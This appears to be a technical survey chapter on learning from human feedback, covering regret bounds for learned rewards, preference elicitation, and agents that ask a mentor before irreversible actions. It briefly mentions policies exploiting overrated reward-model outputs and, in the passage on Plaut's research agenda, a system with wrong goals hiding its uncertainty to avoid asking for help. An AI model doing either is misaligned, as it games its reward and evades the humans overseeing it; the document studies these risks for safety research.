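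Lowering the floor requires more information about each person. With many comparisons from the same person, the learner could work out that person's utilities up to a constant. Even two comparisons per person can help if the learner records which answers came from the same person. If everyone in the example compared the special output with two others and made the two choices independently, about 31% would choose the special output both times, compared with 25% if they chose by fair coin toss. The learning method also has to use this pattern. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same floor still applies to any method that rarely selects an output that loses to every other by majority vote. Nash learning and standard training both have this property when the system's movement is unrestricted.

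## From error about the goal to loss in behaviour

An error in the learned score does harm only if it changes what the system does. A learner that overrates every setting by 0.3 still chooses the best one, while a much smaller error at a single setting can make it choose a worse one. The loss depends on which behaviours the errors affect and on how the system chooses between them.

### A bound of twice the error

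Let $f$ be the true score and $\hat f$ the learned one, and suppose they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every behaviour. The system chooses $\hat x$, the behaviour with the highest learned score, although $x^*$ is really the best. Its regret is

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) = \big[f(x^*) - \hat f(x^*)\big] + \big[\hat f(x^*) - \hat f(\hat x)\big] + \big[\hat f(\hat x) - f(\hat x)\big].$$

The outer two brackets are at most $\varepsilon$ each. The middle one is never positive, because no behaviour has a higher learned score than $\hat x$. The regret is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$.

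The example with ten exact ratings attains this bound. If all the ratings are 0, the halfway curve is 0 everywhere and its error is at most 0.05. All settings tie, so the learner may choose setting 0.10. But the true score could be −0.05 there and 0.05 at setting 0.20, making the loss 0.10.

The learner can halve this loss by breaking ties in favour of settings that people have rated, since the halfway curve always reaches its highest value at a rated setting. No setting scores more than 0.05 above the highest rating, so the learner then loses at most 0.05.

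If $\varepsilon$ limits the error in the reward for each step rather than for a whole course of action, the errors add up. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound on the loss grows from $2\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon/(1-0.9) = 20\varepsilon$.

The $2\varepsilon$ bound is a guarantee, not a floor. To prove a floor on regret, one needs two indistinguishable intentions, $f_1$ and $f_2$, that also call for different behaviour. Adding up the regret of a behaviour under both intentions shows that, whatever the learner does, its regret under one of them is at least

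$$\tfrac12\big[\max f_1 + \max f_2 - \max (f_1 + f_2)\big].$$

If $f_2$ is $f_1$ plus any constant, this is zero. In the earlier choice between writing an outline and attempting a full report, the outline was worth 0.9 under one intention and 0.1 under the other, and the attempt was worth 0.5 under both, so the formula gives $\tfrac12(0.9 + 0.5 - 1) = 0.2$. Either fixed choice could lose 0.4, but a learner that tosses a coin loses 0.2 on average under both intentions.

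### Why a small average error guarantees little

The $2\varepsilon$ bound holds only if the error is limited for every behaviour, but developers usually measure the average error. Suppose a system can choose among 10,000 behaviours. Its learned scores are exactly right for 9,900 of them, the best of which is worth 0.9. The other 100 are worth 0, but the system scores them at 1. The average error is only 0.01, yet the system chooses one of those 100 and loses 0.9. A test on 50 randomly chosen behaviours would include none of the overrated ones about 60% of the time.

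The more behaviours the system considers, the more likely it is to find an overrated one. Suppose 1% of behaviours are overrated. If the system takes the highest-scoring of ten random behaviours, the chance that the ten include an overrated one is about 10%. With 100 behaviours the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, some realistic distributions of training data still allow high regret. This can happen because a bad behaviour may be rare in the data. If it makes up less than 1% of the data, a learned reward function can overrate it by the full range of the score, be right about everything else, and still have an average error below 0.01. Collecting different data may not solve the problem, because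 if there are more than 100 separate bad behaviours, at least one must make up less than 1% of any data set. Fluri and colleagues also show that similar problems persist when training penalises the system for moving away from its original behaviour.

Data often come from the system being trained, so they mostly cover what that system tends to do. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues point out that earlier work mainly checked how well a system performs when trained alongside its reward function. They study the failures that occur when the same reward function is used to train a new system from scratch. The new system may try behaviours that the data hardly cover.

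### Coverage

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, calculate how low the average error must be for a system that chooses one response to each prompt. If a response makes up a share $p$ of the data for its prompt, its *coverage coefficient* is $1/p$, so a high coefficient means poor coverage. Let $C$ be the average over prompts of the largest coefficient among the responses that the learner might rank first. Let $\gamma^2$ be the average squared error in the learned scores, after subtracting the average error for each prompt, which doesn't affect the choice. Then

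$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{C-1}\;\gamma .$$

The proof follows the $2\varepsilon$ argument, but replaces $\varepsilon$ with a limit on each response's error. A response with share $p$ has an error of at most $\sqrt{1/p - 1}$ times the root-mean-square error for its prompt, since a larger error would push the root-mean-square above its actual value. Averaging over prompts then gives the bound.

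An error of 1 on 1% of the data makes $\gamma$ about 0.1. If the rarest response that the learner might choose also makes up 1% of the data, $C$ is 100 and the bound is about 2, which is too large to be informative when scores lie between 0 and 1. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the learner would have to reduce $\gamma$ to 0.005. With two responses that each make up half of the data, $C$ is 2, and $\gamma = 0.1$ guarantees a regret of at most 0.2.

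The learner can do better by being pessimistic. For each policy (a rule that assigns a response to every prompt), it subtracts $\gamma\sqrt{C_\pi - 1}$ from the policy's estimated value, where $C_\pi$ is the average coefficient of the responses the policy chooses. It then picks the policy with the highest remaining value. With this method, the guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. If the best response to each prompt makes up half of the data, the regret is at most $2\gamma$, even if other responses are very rare. However, the learner has to know $\gamma$ and how often each response appears in the data. It may have no good estimate of $\gamma$ if its model of people's scores is wrong in unknown ways.

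Lee and colleagues also prove a lower bound that covers every possible learner. Suppose the learner receives $N$ noisy ratings between 0 and 1 that it did not choose, and considers $M$ possible score functions. Let $m$ be the average squared error of the best of these functions. Within certain limits on $m$ and $N$, they construct problems on which any learner's worst-case expected regret is at least

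$$\frac{1}{48}\left(\sqrt{C\,m} + \sqrt{\frac{C \log_2 M}{N}}\right).$$

For $C = 100$, $m = 0.0003$, $M = 2^{100}$ and 10,000 ratings, the bound is about 0.024. Collecting four times as many ratings halves the second term but leaves the first unchanged. However, the number of prompts on which the model is wrong may grow with $N$ in the construction, so the first term is not a floor on the loss for one fixed problem with unlimited ratings. Both terms grow with $\sqrt{C}$, so poor coverage amplifies both kinds of error for every learner.

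### Fitting single ratings or differences

A learner with numerical ratings can fit each rating separately (*pointwise*) or fit the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt (*pairwise*). Lee and colleagues give an example in which this choice determines whether the system behaves well.

In one reading of their example, half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. People rate any answer to an easy task 0.75 higher than the same kind of answer to a hard one. They also rate a careful answer 0.125 higher than a quick one on both kinds of task. In the data, only a quarter of the answers to easy tasks are careful, compared with three quarters of the answers to hard tasks. Careful answers therefore average 0.3125 and quick ones 0.5625, even though careful answers are rated higher on both kinds of task.

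The learner has two score functions to choose from, both of which ignore task difficulty. One gives careful answers 0.125 and quick ones 0, which is the right difference. The other uses the average ratings, 0.3125 for careful answers and 0.5625 for quick ones. Pointwise fitting selects the averages because their mean squared error is 0.11, compared with 0.28 for the first function. The system then always gives quick answers and loses 0.125 each time. With 35 or more tasks in the data, this happens at least 95% of the time, and more data make it more certain.

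Pairwise fitting selects the right function once the data contain both a careful and a quick answer to the same task, because comparing the two cancels the bonus for easy tasks. With two answers to each of 35 tasks, it fails with probability below one in ten million. The loss of 0.125 therefore comes from the fitting method, not from any unavoidable error, since the same ratings are enough to avoid it.

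Lee and colleagues found that pointwise fitting had lower regret than pairwise fitting in simulations where people's ratings contained no such bonus and few pairs contained answers of different quality. They also compared the two methods on a language model's responses, using scores from three existing reward models in place of human ratings. Pairwise fitting had lower regret for all three when each prompt had 64 or more scored responses, and its regret was 10% to 24% lower with 512.

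### Finding the best behaviour without learning every score

If the class of possible intentions is convex and symmetric, finding a good behaviour takes almost as much feedback in the worst case as learning the score of every behaviour. Wasilkowski and Novak established in the 1980s that, for such classes, even estimating the highest score is about as hard as learning the whole score function.

To see why, let $r$ be the floor for learning the whole function from exact ratings, with error measured at the point where it is largest. If all the ratings are 0, the true function could be 0 everywhere, or it could rise to $r$ somewhere. The highest score is 0 in one case and $r$ in the other, so any estimate of it could be wrong by at least $r/2$. Learning the whole function would give an estimate of the highest score that is wrong by at most $r$, so aiming only for the highest score reduces the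 error by at most a factor of 2. The argument also covers adaptive questions, because an adversary can answer 0 every time.

Foucart finds the exact error under the slope limit, including for inexact ratings. The best rule for estimating the highest score takes the highest rating and adds half the greatest distance from any setting to its nearest rated one. For ten evenly spaced ratings, it adds 0.025. A learner that used the highest rating alone would never overestimate the highest score but could underestimate it by up to 0.05. Foucart also points out that the peak of the best estimated curve is generally too low to be the best estimate of the maximum.

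The table compares this with the error in the whole score function and the regret from choosing a setting. Each figure is for the best rule given ten evenly spaced ratings.

| Task | Exact ratings | Ratings wrong by up to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the score of every setting | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Estimate the highest score | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| Choose a setting (regret) | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Choosing a setting is harder than estimating the highest score, because the learner also has to know where that score occurs. People may have overrated the chosen setting by 0.02 and underrated the settings around the best one by 0.02, so rating error can add 0.04 to the loss.

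With ten adjustable settings, estimating the highest score to within 0.05 takes $5^{10}$ ratings, about 9.8 million. Finding a combination whose score is within 0.05 of the highest takes about ten billion, as many as learning the whole function. The earlier argument about covering the range with cubes still applies if the learner's final choice counts as one more point, because the true score could be 0 at that choice and at every rated combination, but exceed 0.05 at a combination these points leave uncovered.

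Other classes can make the search much easier. Suppose the assistant again has one setting, and the score is known to rise to a peak and then fall. A learner can compare the ratings of two settings, discard the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeat. Golden-section search places the settings so that each further rating shrinks the remaining range by 38%. After ten exact ratings, the peak lies within a stretch of length 0.013 that contains a rated setting, so the regret is at most 0.013. Learning the whole score function would still leave a worst-case error of at least 0.025, because the peak might be at setting 1, in which case the score only rises, as in the earlier problem. With 20 ratings, the regret is at most about 0.0001, while the worst-case error for the whole function is still at least 0.0125.

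This class isn't symmetric, because turning a peak upside down gives a valley. The search also depends on very accurate ratings, since scores near the peak may be almost equal.

### Two rules for acting on a feasible set

So far the system has mostly acted on a single estimate. It could instead keep the whole feasible set and choose a behaviour that is acceptable under every intention in it. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, compare two ways to do this. They describe each option by a list of features $x$, and a person's intention by a list of weights $u$, so that the option is worth $u \cdot x$ to that person. With $R$ for the set of options and $U$ for the feasible set, the two rules are

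$$\max_{x \in R}\, \min_{u \in U}\; u \cdot x \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{x \in R}\, \max_{u \in U}\, \Big[\max_{x' \in R} u \cdot x' - u \cdot x\Big].$$

The rule on the left maximises *worst-case utility*, the option's value to the person who likes it least. The rule on the right minimises *worst-case regret*, the most that anyone could lose compared with their favourite option.

Vayanos and colleagues prove that if the set of options is convex, for example a polyhedron, asking questions does not improve the guarantee on worst-case utility.

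Suppose an assistant can divide its effort between speed and thoroughness in any proportion. It spends a share $t$ on speed and the rest on thoroughness. A person gives speed a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and thoroughness a weight $1-w$, so the result is worth $wt + (1-w)(1-t)$ to them. If the assistant divides its effort equally, the result is worth 0.5 to everyone. Asking the person questions cannot raise this guarantee, because someone with $w = 0.5$ values every division of effort at exactly 0.5.

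The *minimax theorem*, which John von Neumann published in 1928, shows that such a person always exists under these conditions. If both sets are convex and the feasible set is also closed and bounded, then

$$\max_{x \in R}\, \min_{u \in U}\; u \cdot x \;=\; \min_{u \in U}\, \max_{x \in R}\; u \cdot x .$$

The left-hand side is what the learner can guarantee without asking anything. The right-hand side is the value of the best option for the person who is hardest to please. Since the two are equal, the learner cannot guarantee more even if it learns everyone's weights exactly.

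The theorem of Vayanos and colleagues covers comparisons that the learner fixes in advance, with a limit on the total error in the answers. It assumes that the possible weights form a bounded, full-dimensional polyhedron, although they note that they could relax this to allow constraints such as weights adding up to 1. The argument about the person who is hardest to please doesn't depend on the kind of question, so it also covers adaptive comparisons and exact ratings.

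Convexity of the options is essential. If the assistant must put all its effort into either speed or thoroughness, either choice could be worth 0 to someone, so it can guarantee only 0 without asking. After asking the person for one comparison between the two, it can choose the one they prefer, which must be worth at least 0.5 to them. But if the assistant may choose by tossing a coin, and people care only about the average value, it can guarantee 0.5 without asking. Allowing random choices makes any list of options convex in this sense.

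Regret behaves differently even when the options are convex. In the example with divisible effort, an equal division has the lowest worst-case regret, which is 0.5 because someone who cares only about speed could have had 1. If the assistant asks whether the person prefers speed or thoroughness and puts all its effort into whichever they prefer, its regret falls to 0, but its guaranteed utility stays at 0.5. Under the utility rule, the assistant could ignore the answer and keep dividing its effort equally, since this still achieves the best possible guarantee.

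The minimax theorem does not apply to regret because regret is convex in the weights, and the theorem requires a function that is concave in the weights when they are chosen to maximise it. If the theorem did apply, the learner could do as well without seeing the weights as it could by choosing its option after seeing them. It could then guarantee zero regret without asking any questions, which is false in the example. Questions can reduce worst-case regret because they give the learner some information about the weights.

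When the options form a finite list, questions can improve both guarantees. Vayanos and colleagues tested this on randomly generated problems, using a scale where 0 is the worst-case utility without questions and 1 is the worst-case utility with full knowledge. Ten well-chosen comparisons fixed in advance averaged 0.78, while ten random ones averaged 0.56. Ten adaptive comparisons reached 0.91, but that figure is the lowest result among 50 simulated people, so it doesn't cover every possible person. The best questions also depend on which guarantee they are meant to improve. In a smaller test, questions chosen to reduce regret left 53% of the original worst-case regret, while questions chosen to raise worst-case utility left 58%.

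Regret suits human feedback because it doesn't change if every option becomes more valuable to a person by the same amount. Comparisons between options cannot reveal such a change, but it can alter which option has the highest worst-case utility. But minimising regret can lead to riskier behaviour. Suppose an assistant can make a backup, which is worth 1 under every possible intention, or reorganise someone's files, which is worth 10 under one intention and −5 under another. It would make the backup if it were maximising worst-case utility. Minimising worst-case regret leads it to reorganise the files, even if the harm could not be undone, because the regret is at most 6 for reorganising and 9 for making the backup.

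## Asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

An assistant that destroys the only copy of someone's files can't make up for it by working well afterwards. In the earlier results, the learner either finished asking before it acted or could offset a bad decision with later good ones. A learner that asks questions while it works, and could do permanent damage with one wrong action, has to ask often enough to be safe but not so often that it is useless.

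### Payoffs that multiply

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) model this situation in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Suppose an assistant maintains a company's servers. In each round it receives a software update, described by an input $x_t$, and takes an action $y_t$, either installing the update at once or postponing it. Installing a faulty update could destroy data, and postponing an urgent one could let an attacker in. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability that the round passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ rounds is therefore the product of the payoffs.

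Small risks matter when payoffs are multiplied across rounds. A payoff of 0.9999 in every round looks nearly perfect on average, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 rounds is only 37%.

The assistant can also ask a mentor, such as an experienced administrator, whose policy $\pi^m$ assigns an action to every input. The mentor shows the right action for the current update, and the assistant takes it. The assistant never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Its regret is

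$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

If the mentor is perfectly safe, this regret is the assistant's probability of causing a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues want both the expected regret and the share of rounds in which the assistant asks for help to tend to zero as $T$ grows. They require this of the total regret, whereas learning theorists usually require it only of the average regret per round.

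The assistant can reuse the mentor's advice because of an assumption called *local generalization*:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert .$$

Following advice about a similar update $x'$ is almost as safe as following advice about the current update $x$. If $L = 1$ and $x$ and $x'$ are 0.01 apart, using the advice about $x'$ adds at most 0.01 to the risk.

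### Why occasional questions can fail

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, any algorithm's worst-case expected regret tends to 1 if the share of rounds in which it asks for help tends to zero. The assistant may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when the mentor would be certain to avoid one.

Suppose the assistant handles a million updates, with inputs drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and may ask 100 questions. The range is split into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is safe there. The safe action always pays 1. The other action also pays 1 at the edges of the section, but its payoff falls with slope 1 to 0.99995 in the middle. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. Asking about one section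 therefore gives the assistant no information about any other.

The 100 questions leave at least 9,900 sections untested. In each of these, the assistant cannot tell the two possible mentors apart, so it is wrong half the time on average. It therefore takes about 495,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 0.000025. These risks add up to 12.4, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-12.4}$, or four in a million.

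The number of sections must lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With only 100 sections, the assistant could ask about every one. With a million, each wrong action would carry so little risk that even an assistant that was always wrong would avoid catastrophe at least 61% of the time.

Asking more often reduces the risk only slowly. If the assistant asks one question for every 100 updates, 10,000 in all, it still has more than a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe in a version with 20,000 sections. The risk is the same with ten times as many updates, questions and sections. In this construction, the risk depends on the share of rounds in which the assistant asks, not on the number of answers it has collected.

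### Mentors whose behaviour can be learned

The construction allows the mentor to follow any of $2^{10{,}000}$ patterns. The positive theorem instead assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the assistant knows and is simple enough to learn. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*. This is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner, which predicts the mentor's actions one by one and sees the right action after each prediction.

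The other condition is that the policy class has a finite *VC dimension* and the inputs are not too concentrated. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every way of assigning one of two actions to each input is matched by some policy in the class. The inputs are *$\sigma$-smooth* if no region is ever more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution.

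Suppose the mentor installs every update up to some threshold size and postpones the rest. The class of such policies has VC dimension 1, because none of them postpones the smaller of two updates and installs the larger. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can always pick the next update from the middle of the range where the threshold may still lie and make the learner's prediction wrong. Smooth inputs rule out this strategy because they cannot keep landing in an ever smaller range.

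The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues achieves both goals under either condition. It gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor in randomly chosen rounds, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. In other rounds it picks a policy at random, favouring those with higher weights. This standard method, called Hedge, limits the *number* of mistakes.

A second rule limits how much each mistake can add to the risk of catastrophe. The assistant acts without asking only if the mentor took the same action on an earlier input within some distance $r$ of the current one. By local generalization, each such action adds at most $Lr$ to the risk, so the total extra chance of catastrophe is at most the number of mistakes times $Lr$. A smaller $r$ lowers the limit on the risk from each mistake but leads to more questions.

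### How risk and the rate of asking both fall

A simpler algorithm from the same paper shows the trade-off in exact numbers. It works for inputs described by one number and handles threshold policies even if an adversary chooses the inputs. The assistant divides the range from 0 to 1 into $g$ equal sections. It asks the mentor the first time an input falls in a section, then repeats the mentor's action for later inputs in that section. Once a section has been used for $T/g$ rounds, the assistant splits it in half and asks when an input falls in a half that does not yet have an answer.

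There are $g$ sections at the start. Each split requires $T/g$ rounds, so there are at most $g$ splits, which create $2g$ new sections. The assistant therefore asks at most $3g$ questions.

With $L = 1$, it can make mistakes only in the section that contains the threshold, and each mistake adds at most $1/g$ to the risk. Before the section is split, these mistakes add at most $T/g^2$ in total. After the split, the half that contains the threshold adds at most $T/(2g^2)$, the next half $T/(4g^2)$, and so on, so the total stays below $2T/g^2$. The table uses $g = T^{3/4}$.

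| Rounds | Most questions | Share of rounds | Limit on extra chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% | 0.02 |
| 100 million | 3 million | 3% | 0.0002 |
| 1 trillion | 3 billion | 0.3% | 0.000002 |

For a fixed number of rounds, halving $g$ halves the maximum number of questions but quadruples the limit on the risk. Longer jobs have a lower total risk only because the assistant plans for them by using smaller sections and asking more questions. Within a single job, risk builds up from round to round.

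These results depend on local generalization. Plaut and colleagues prove that without it, the worst-case regret again tends to 1, even if the inputs are uniformly random and the mentor takes the less common action only within one interval. That interval may be too narrow for the agent to find with a few questions, and one wrong action inside it could be fatal.

### Actions that change what comes next

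The first model compares the assistant and the mentor on the same inputs. If the assistant wrecks the servers and has only trivial updates to handle afterwards, the mentor is scored on those same trivial updates, even if the mentor would not have wrecked the servers. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this flaw. The assistant and the mentor start in the same state, but each then faces the states that result from its own actions. Regret is the difference between their expected total rewards.

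A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and the other leads to 0 forever. Nothing distinguishes them in advance, so a learner without help can only guess. If it guesses wrong and the mentor would have chosen correctly, its regret is $T - 1$.

With a mentor, local generalization and a learnable class of policies, regret and the number of questions both grow as

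$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

for inputs with $n$ features, apart from logarithmic factors. Both therefore tend to zero per round. The proof shows that an algorithm which reliably avoids catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Suppose the assistant's deviations from the mentor's advice change the probabilities of the states it reaches by at most $\delta$ in total. This can cost it about $\delta$ in each of the $T$ rounds, or $\delta T$ altogether. The guarantee against catastrophe makes $\delta$ tend to zero, so the average loss per round does too. Unlike in the first model, however, the total loss may still grow.

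The improvement is very slow when situations have many features. Halving the rate of asking takes 16 times as many rounds with one feature and $2^{22}$ (about 4.2 million) times as many with ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when the number of features is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

### How good the mentor has to be

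All these guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance. If the mentor's own payoff is 0.9999 per round, the mentor has less than a one in 20,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe over 100,000 rounds, so the assistant's regret is close to zero whatever it does. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid applications without such a mentor. If the mentor cannot see the relevant facts, like the evaluator who saw only a log, the assistant would have the same blind spot.

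The theorems also assume that the mentor always gives the same answer to the same input. An administrator who sometimes contradicts earlier advice would violate this assumption.

An assistant that copies its mentor may also miss better behaviour. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) instead compares the learner with the best possible behaviour. According to Plaut and colleagues, this requires an advisor who takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Kosoy's result covers only a finite list of possible environments, each with finitely many states, so it gives no guarantee when every situation is new.

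Help may also be unavailable when a system needs it. In the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut suggests that a system should do nothing or follow a safe fallback until help arrives. He accepts that a system with the wrong goals might hide its uncertainty to avoid asking, so he proposes the approach as part of training, not as a way to catch such systems after deployment.

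### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

The algorithms need to know exactly how far each situation is from earlier ones, and that distance must reflect differences in danger. Plaut and colleagues give the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray, which would normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone would make two very different cases look alike.

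Experiments suggest that recognising novelty is difficult. Plaut reports tests by Czempin and colleagues in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the trained system ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. The system could ask an expert to take over, but using either of two sophisticated novelty detectors to decide when to ask worked no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Asking when even the system's most likely action had a low probability worked better. So did asking with a fixed probability at every step, but only because running to the wrong place was harmless and left time to ask.

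*YRC-Bench* (2025) provides a wider range of environments for testing when a system should hand over control to an expert. The experts are simulated, so the tests do not show whether real people would be available or right.

### Acting cautiously without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option to do nothing, which always earns 0. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The learner knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation, and that rewards change gradually with distance from it.

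Their algorithm acts only within a distance of about $\ln T$ from the familiar situation, and stops acting wherever in this region the evidence shows that acting does harm. For a million rounds, $\ln T$ is about 14, so with a slope limit of 1 a single action can lose at most about 14. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average regret tends to zero, even compared with the best possible policy. No algorithm can guarantee this if all situations are very unfamiliar, because always doing nothing may waste every opportunity, while one trial may lose as much as all the opportunities could gain. Liaw and Plaut also note that any given loss becomes tolerable over a long enough run, so no error in their model is irreparable in every case.

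*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar option, quitting the task, with 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks. Instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The experiment had no comparison prompt that urged caution without offering the option to quit, so the models may have become safer simply because the instructions mentioned risk.

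### Asking before or during deployment

A team that already knows what kind of policy to look for can need far fewer questions if it asks them before deployment. In the threshold example with 100 million updates, 40 questions chosen by bisection would locate the threshold to within $2^{-40}$ and keep the extra risk below 0.0001. The algorithm that asks as it works could need three million questions, because it can only ask about updates that arrive. But bisection requires a mentor who can judge hypothetical updates that differ by less than a trillionth of the range.

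Asking during deployment works better than asking beforehand when there are too many possible situations to cover in advance. Learning the scores of all combinations of ten settings took about ten billion ratings, one for each small cube of combinations. If the assistant's work takes it into only 5,000 of those cubes, it can ask once in each and skip the rest.

A team also cannot foresee every situation. Plaut describes a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and then finds a vase in the way. Nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or unimportant. If such situations add a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe per round, an assistant that can no longer ask for help has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe within a million rounds. An assistant that can still ask may avoid this, provided it recognises the situation as new and can safely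 wait for the answer.

A team can combine the two approaches by collecting answers about foreseeable cases first and keeping a mentor available for the rest. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial data set could significantly improve their bounds, because the assistant would no longer have to ask the mentor about every region.

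## Experiments on choosing which judgements to collect

In theory, 100 adaptive comparisons can locate a person's ideal combination of ten settings as accurately as more than 1,000 fixed ones, if the learner can choose its pairs freely and every answer is correct. Experiments with people and language models rarely meet these conditions. Many report a gain from selecting questions, but few show how much of that gain comes from adapting the questions to earlier answers.

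### A trial on Mechanical Turk

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested the adaptive method of Vayanos and colleagues on people. They recruited 250 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 193 after removing careless and repeated responses. Participants compared policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients get critical care beds when there are too few. The 25 policies each had 16 features, such as the number of life-years saved and the survival rate in each age group.

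Each participant answered ten comparisons chosen by the adaptive method and ten random ones. Half started with the random set, and everyone solved three unrelated puzzles between the two sets. For each set of answers, the same rule then recommended the policy with the highest worst-case utility. In the last question, participants chose between the two recommended policies.

Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 chose the recommendation based on adaptive questions and 61 chose the one based on random questions. The other 38 participants were indifferent, in some cases because the two recommendations were the same policy. Johnston and colleagues describe the result as a 21% improvement because the difference of 33 people is 21% of 155. The figure does not mean that the recommended policies were 21% better. The average guaranteed utility was 0.60 with adaptive questions and 0.52 with random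 ones.

The same people answered both sets of questions, and the same rule made both recommendations, so the gain must come from the questions. But random questions are a weak control. In the simulations by Vayanos and colleagues, choosing better questions in advance produced well over half of the improvement from random to adaptive comparisons. If the same is true of people, a good fixed questionnaire would have achieved much of the trial's gain.

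Theory also gives little reason to expect a large gain from adaptation with only ten questions. The 16 feature weights add up to 1, so they vary in 15 dimensions. Each comparison cuts this space with a plane, and any ten planes are all parallel to some direction. If a person's answers all fit the centre of the set of possible weights, they do not show where the true weights lie on the line through the centre in that direction. This holds for both fixed and adaptive comparisons, and their error floors differ greatly only when there are several comparisons per dimension. The questions could still help in the trial because choosing among 25 policies does not require knowing all the weights.

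### Three sources of improvement

Experiments on selecting feedback often combine three sources of improvement: better questions chosen in advance, questions adapted to earlier answers, and more accurate answers. A team that replaces random questions for crowd workers with adaptive questions for experts changes all three at once. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats choosing comparisons and choosing annotators as separate decisions.

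To isolate the effect of adaptation, an experiment would compare adaptive questions with the best fixed list. Both groups would draw on the same pool of questions, ask the same people for the same number of answers, and use the same method to learn from them. A simpler control would give each person the list that the adaptive method chose for someone else. In the Mechanical Turk trial, 128 of the 193 participants gave a sequence of answers that nobody else gave, so with this control most people would have received questions adapted to answers that differed from their own.

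Even this design would not keep accuracy exactly equal, because adaptive methods often ask about near ties, where people make more mistakes. Repeating a few questions would show how much less consistent the answers had become.

### Expert labels at Google

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, report an experiment that changed all three sources together. They trained two small language models, Gemini Nano-1 and Nano-2, to recognise ads that break Google's rules, such as clickbait. They compared training on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with training on 250 to 450 labels from experts, collected over five or six rounds. In each round, the current model labelled a large number of ads. The researchers then looked for very similar ads with different labels, asked experts about them, and trained the model on some of the experts'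 answers.

The outcome measure was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when a model agrees with experts no more often than it would by chance and 1 when it always agrees.

| Model and task | Crowd labels | Selected expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nano-1, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Nano-1, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Nano-2, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Nano-2, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved considerably, while the smaller one only matched its baseline. The number of labels fell by a factor of 220 to 400. The factor of 10,000 in the title refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results.

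Much of the gain may come from more accurate labels. Experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one, while crowd workers agreed with the experts at only 0.59 and 0.41. Krause and Chang say that labels need a kappa above 0.8 to outperform crowd labels reliably. The share of rule-breaking ads in the labelled data also rose, from about 5% to 40%. Fewer than 1% of ads in normal traffic are clickbait, so 450 random ads would contain at most about four examples. A fixed sample could include more by favouring ads that the untrained model rates as likely clickbait. If experts labelled such a sample, the remaining difference in performance would show how much adaptive selection helps. Crowd workers could also label the adaptively selected ads, to show how much label accuracy matters.

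The test ads came from the same selection process as the expert-labelled training ads, which may also have favoured the models trained on them.

### Language models with simulated judges

Most recent experiments on language models use another model in place of human judges. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on choices simulated by a reward model. That reward model was based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and had learned from real human feedback. With fewer than 20,000 simulated choices, their method matched standard offline training on 200,000. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had already reported a large reduction in queries, but their method updated only the reward model, not the language model.

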